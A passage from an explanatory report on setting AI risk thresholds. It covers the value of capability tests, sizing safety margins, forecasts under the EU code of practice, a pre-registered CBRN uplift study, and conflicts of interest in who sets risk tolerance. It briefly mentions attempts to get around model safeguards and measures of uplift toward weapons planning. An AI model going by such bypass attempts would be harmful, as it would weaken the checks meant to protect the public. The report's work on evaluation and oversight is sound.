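More testing is often the best option. In the table, both tests give a false alarm for 10% of models below the threshold. The stronger test has a sensitivity of 90% and the weaker one 50%. The last two columns give the most a developer should pay for each test. These amounts assume the developer can wait for the result before exposing anyone to the model.

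| Probability of a crossing before the test | Better choice without a test | Value of the stronger test | Value of the weaker test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No safeguard | $5.4 million | $2.2 million |
| 20% | Either | $12.8 million | $6.4 million |
| 25% | Safeguard | $11.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 40% | Safeguard | $7.6 million | $0 |

For example, if the developer puts the probability of a crossing at 25% and has no test, it would adopt the safeguard and pay $20 million. With the stronger test, it has a 30% chance of getting a positive result and paying for the safeguard, an expected cost of $6 million. It also has a 2.5% chance of missing a crossing, an expected loss of $2.5 million. The total is $8.5 million, which is $11.5 million less than without the test.

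The stronger test is worth at least $5.4 million at any probability between the bounds, so people who disagree about the probability can still agree to pay $5 million for it. The weaker test is worth nothing if the probability is 40%, because a negative result would lower it only to 27% and the developer would still adopt the safeguard.

If harm could occur while the tests run, for instance because staff already use the model internally, the developer can apply the safeguard first and remove it if the results are reassuring. This has little downside when the safeguard is easy to reverse, such as a limit on which employees have access. There is more reason to wait for the results when the safeguard would be hard to undo.

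Each rule also affects developers' incentive to test well. If a developer must add safeguards whenever the upper bound exceeds the cut-off, it has a reason to test well, because poor testing widens the bounds and makes safeguards more likely. If it must act only when the lower bound exceeds the cut-off, weak tests make it less likely that it will have to act.

### How large a safety margin should be

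A safety margin sets the level that triggers action below the level evaluators believe is dangerous. Under the EU code of practice, developers have to apply such margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the margins must allow for abilities that emerge after the assessment, weak capability elicitation, and people getting around the safeguards. The overview gives no formula for the size of the margins.

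Evaluators can calculate a size from uncertainty they have already stated. If they measure ability in doublings of the time horizon and their errors follow a normal distribution, then

margin = z × σ + t/D + b

Here σ is the standard deviation of the combined error in the model's measured ability and the position of the threshold. The value of z depends on the probability of a crossing that the developer will tolerate before acting, and is 0.84 for 20% and 1.64 for 5%. Under the decision rule, that probability is c/L, and a developer should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds it. The second term is the expected growth before the next test, where t is the time until that test and D is the doubling time. The last term, b, is the gain that evaluators expect attackers to get from better elicitation.

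The next table applies this to a threshold of 167 hours. As in the earlier example, the standard deviation is 1 doubling for the model's ability and 2 for the threshold. Tests take place every six months, horizons double every 131 days, and b is zero.

| What the margin covers | Horizon that triggers action, 20% tolerated | Horizon that triggers action, 5% tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Error in measuring the model | 93 hours | 53 hours |
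| Also uncertainty about the threshold | 45 hours | 13 hours |
| Also six months of growth | 17 hours | 5 hours |

If better tools could double the horizon, b would be 1 and the figures in the last row would halve. A developer that finds these levels too restrictive can raise them by testing more often or by studying where the danger begins. It can also accept a higher probability, but it should say so.

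The calculation is least reliable when the tolerated probability is very small, because the result then depends on the far tail of the distribution, where a normal curve may be badly wrong. Estimating b also requires a guess about techniques nobody has tried. METR's work on an example framework for developers suggests informing that guess with past cases in which evaluators underestimated a model.

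### Forecasts under the EU code of practice

A developer also needs to know whether its safeguards will be ready in time. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Measure 1.1 of the code's safety and security chapter asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They must justify the estimate and state their assumptions, and can use forecasting methods, surveys or professional judgement. The code does not specify which method is best. Signatories acknowledge in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) that determining the most effective methods for making models safe "remains an evolving challenge".

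METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the requirement into a template. The developer fills in a probability of exceeding its highest tier within a certain number of months, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the date, its reasons, its assumptions and the main sources of uncertainty. The framework also includes a measurable tier for cyber attacks, which a model reaches if it solves, half of the time, problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR offers the framework as an illustration and says in its November 2025 update that it does not consider it state of the art.

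The percentiles are more useful than a single date. Suppose a developer gives 6, 15 and 36 months for when its model will exceed the tier, and its safeguards will take nine months to build. A smooth curve through the percentiles gives about a 24% chance that the model will exceed the tier within nine months, before the safeguards are ready. If the cut-off for acting is 20%, the developer should start building now. If it used only the median of 15 months, it would conclude that it could wait six months before starting.

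Companies might also combine their forecasts. In March 2026, the European Commission's taskforce of signatories considered pooling estimates into an industry-wide view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The pool would be small, since the drafters assumed that the chapter's obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes. The taskforce met again on 17 July, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports no decision by the EU's AI Office about pooling.

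Pooling companies' forecasts could expose a company that gives a much lower chance of crossing a threshold than its competitors do. It would be less effective at cancelling errors, since the companies all watch the same benchmarks and trends. A regulator who needs to know when the first model will cross also couldn't rely on the average. If ten companies each give a 10% chance of crossing within a year, the average is 10%. The chance that at least one of them crosses is 65% if the outcomes are independent, and 10% only if they would all cross together. Regulators would need the separate forecasts and an estimate of how closely the companies' progress is linked.

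### Fixing the cut-off before the results

Even a good forecast or test leaves room for argument if people choose the standard after seeing the result. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set numerical standards beforehand. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tested whether an unreleased model helped 527 non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some participants had only internet search, some had the model from the start, and others planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

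To meet the main criterion, called material uplift, the model had to improve scores on at least one measure in both new and revised plans. The improvement had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for multiple comparisons, and at least 10% of the measure's range. Only the radiological plans met this criterion. Amazon then added protective training and updated its content filters, and in a further test, the model no longer exceeded the cut-offs.

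A secondary criterion was that experts rate at least 10% of the sampled material as matching expert-level instruction. The model exceeded this threshold in all four fields, with shares from 19% for biological weapons to 69% for chemical weapons. If the researchers had been free to choose a criterion after seeing the results, they could have reported alarming results in either four fields or one.

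Failing to meet the main criterion does not rule out a real effect. Suppose a model really raises scores by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. If researchers compare 45 people using the model with 90 working without it, and correct for 20 comparisons, they would find a significant difference only about 20% of the time. The chance of meeting the full criterion would be even lower, because the revised plans also have to show an improvement.

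A 5% significance level mainly protects against false alarms. In the safeguard example, a false alarm costs $20 million, while a missed crossing costs $80 million more than adopting the safeguard would have. A developer with those costs should reverse the burden of proof and require the upper end of the interval for the improvement to lie below 10 points. If the measured improvement were 2 points, the ordinary 95% interval would run from about −7 to 11 points, so the study would neither show material uplift nor rule it out.

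Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' scores are projections. They also expect the cut-offs to need recalibration as models improve. Recalibration may be justified, but it gives a developer another chance to choose a convenient standard, so outsiders would need to see the old cut-off, the new one and the reason for the change.

### Who sets the tolerance and who judges

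To apply any of these rules, a developer has to say how much risk it accepts. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve company frameworks they reviewed expresses this as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it does not say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. xAI's framework mentions more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. No company documents a process for setting its tolerance or a numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

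Without published risk tolerances, outsiders can't tell whether "low risk" means the same thing at two companies, or whether one company has quietly become less strict. METR quotes an example of a possible tolerance: at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. People can challenge a published figure like this, for example by pointing out that if the risk were at that limit every year, the chance of at least one such event in five years would be 41%.

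A company's own interests can also lead it to set a higher cut-off than would suit the public, because it pays the full cost of a safeguard but may bear only part of the loss. In the example with a $20 million safeguard and a $100 million loss, a company that would bear a tenth of the loss saves at most $10 million by adopting the safeguard. The safeguard would not be worthwhile for the company at any probability, although the public would want it at any probability above 20%.

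The company usually also estimates the probability, and it benefits from a low answer. It can get one without lying if it chooses the 14% over the 25%, stops testing after a reassuring result, or asks again only the staff whose answers were worrying. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who forecast extinction tend to overestimate the risk, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study the subject, and partly because some scoring rules penalize underestimates of rare events much more than overestimates. Correcting for one group's bias could make the other group's estimates worse.

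Competition can also push companies to weaken their thresholds. Anterola and colleagues argue that when outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company with weak ones can claim to be as careful as its rivals, which gives those rivals a reason to weaken their own. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let the companies judge safeguards partly by what competitors do. According to CADE, the AI Office said at the July 2026 taskforce meeting that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

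Few companies have internal checks strong enough to offset these incentives. In Stelling and colleagues' review, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the decision-maker also record what they do not understand about the safety argument and whether it matters. This would make it harder for an executive to approve a release based on a document that nobody involved in the decision could explain.

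Having different parties set the limits and estimate the risk would help more. A regulator could decide, before any results are in, what probability to tolerate and how large a loss counts. The developer would supply the tests and its own estimate with bounds, and evaluators who gain nothing from the release would make a second estimate from the same evidence. If one estimate was above the tolerated probability and the other below it, the regulator could require the safeguard until further tests resolved the disagreement.
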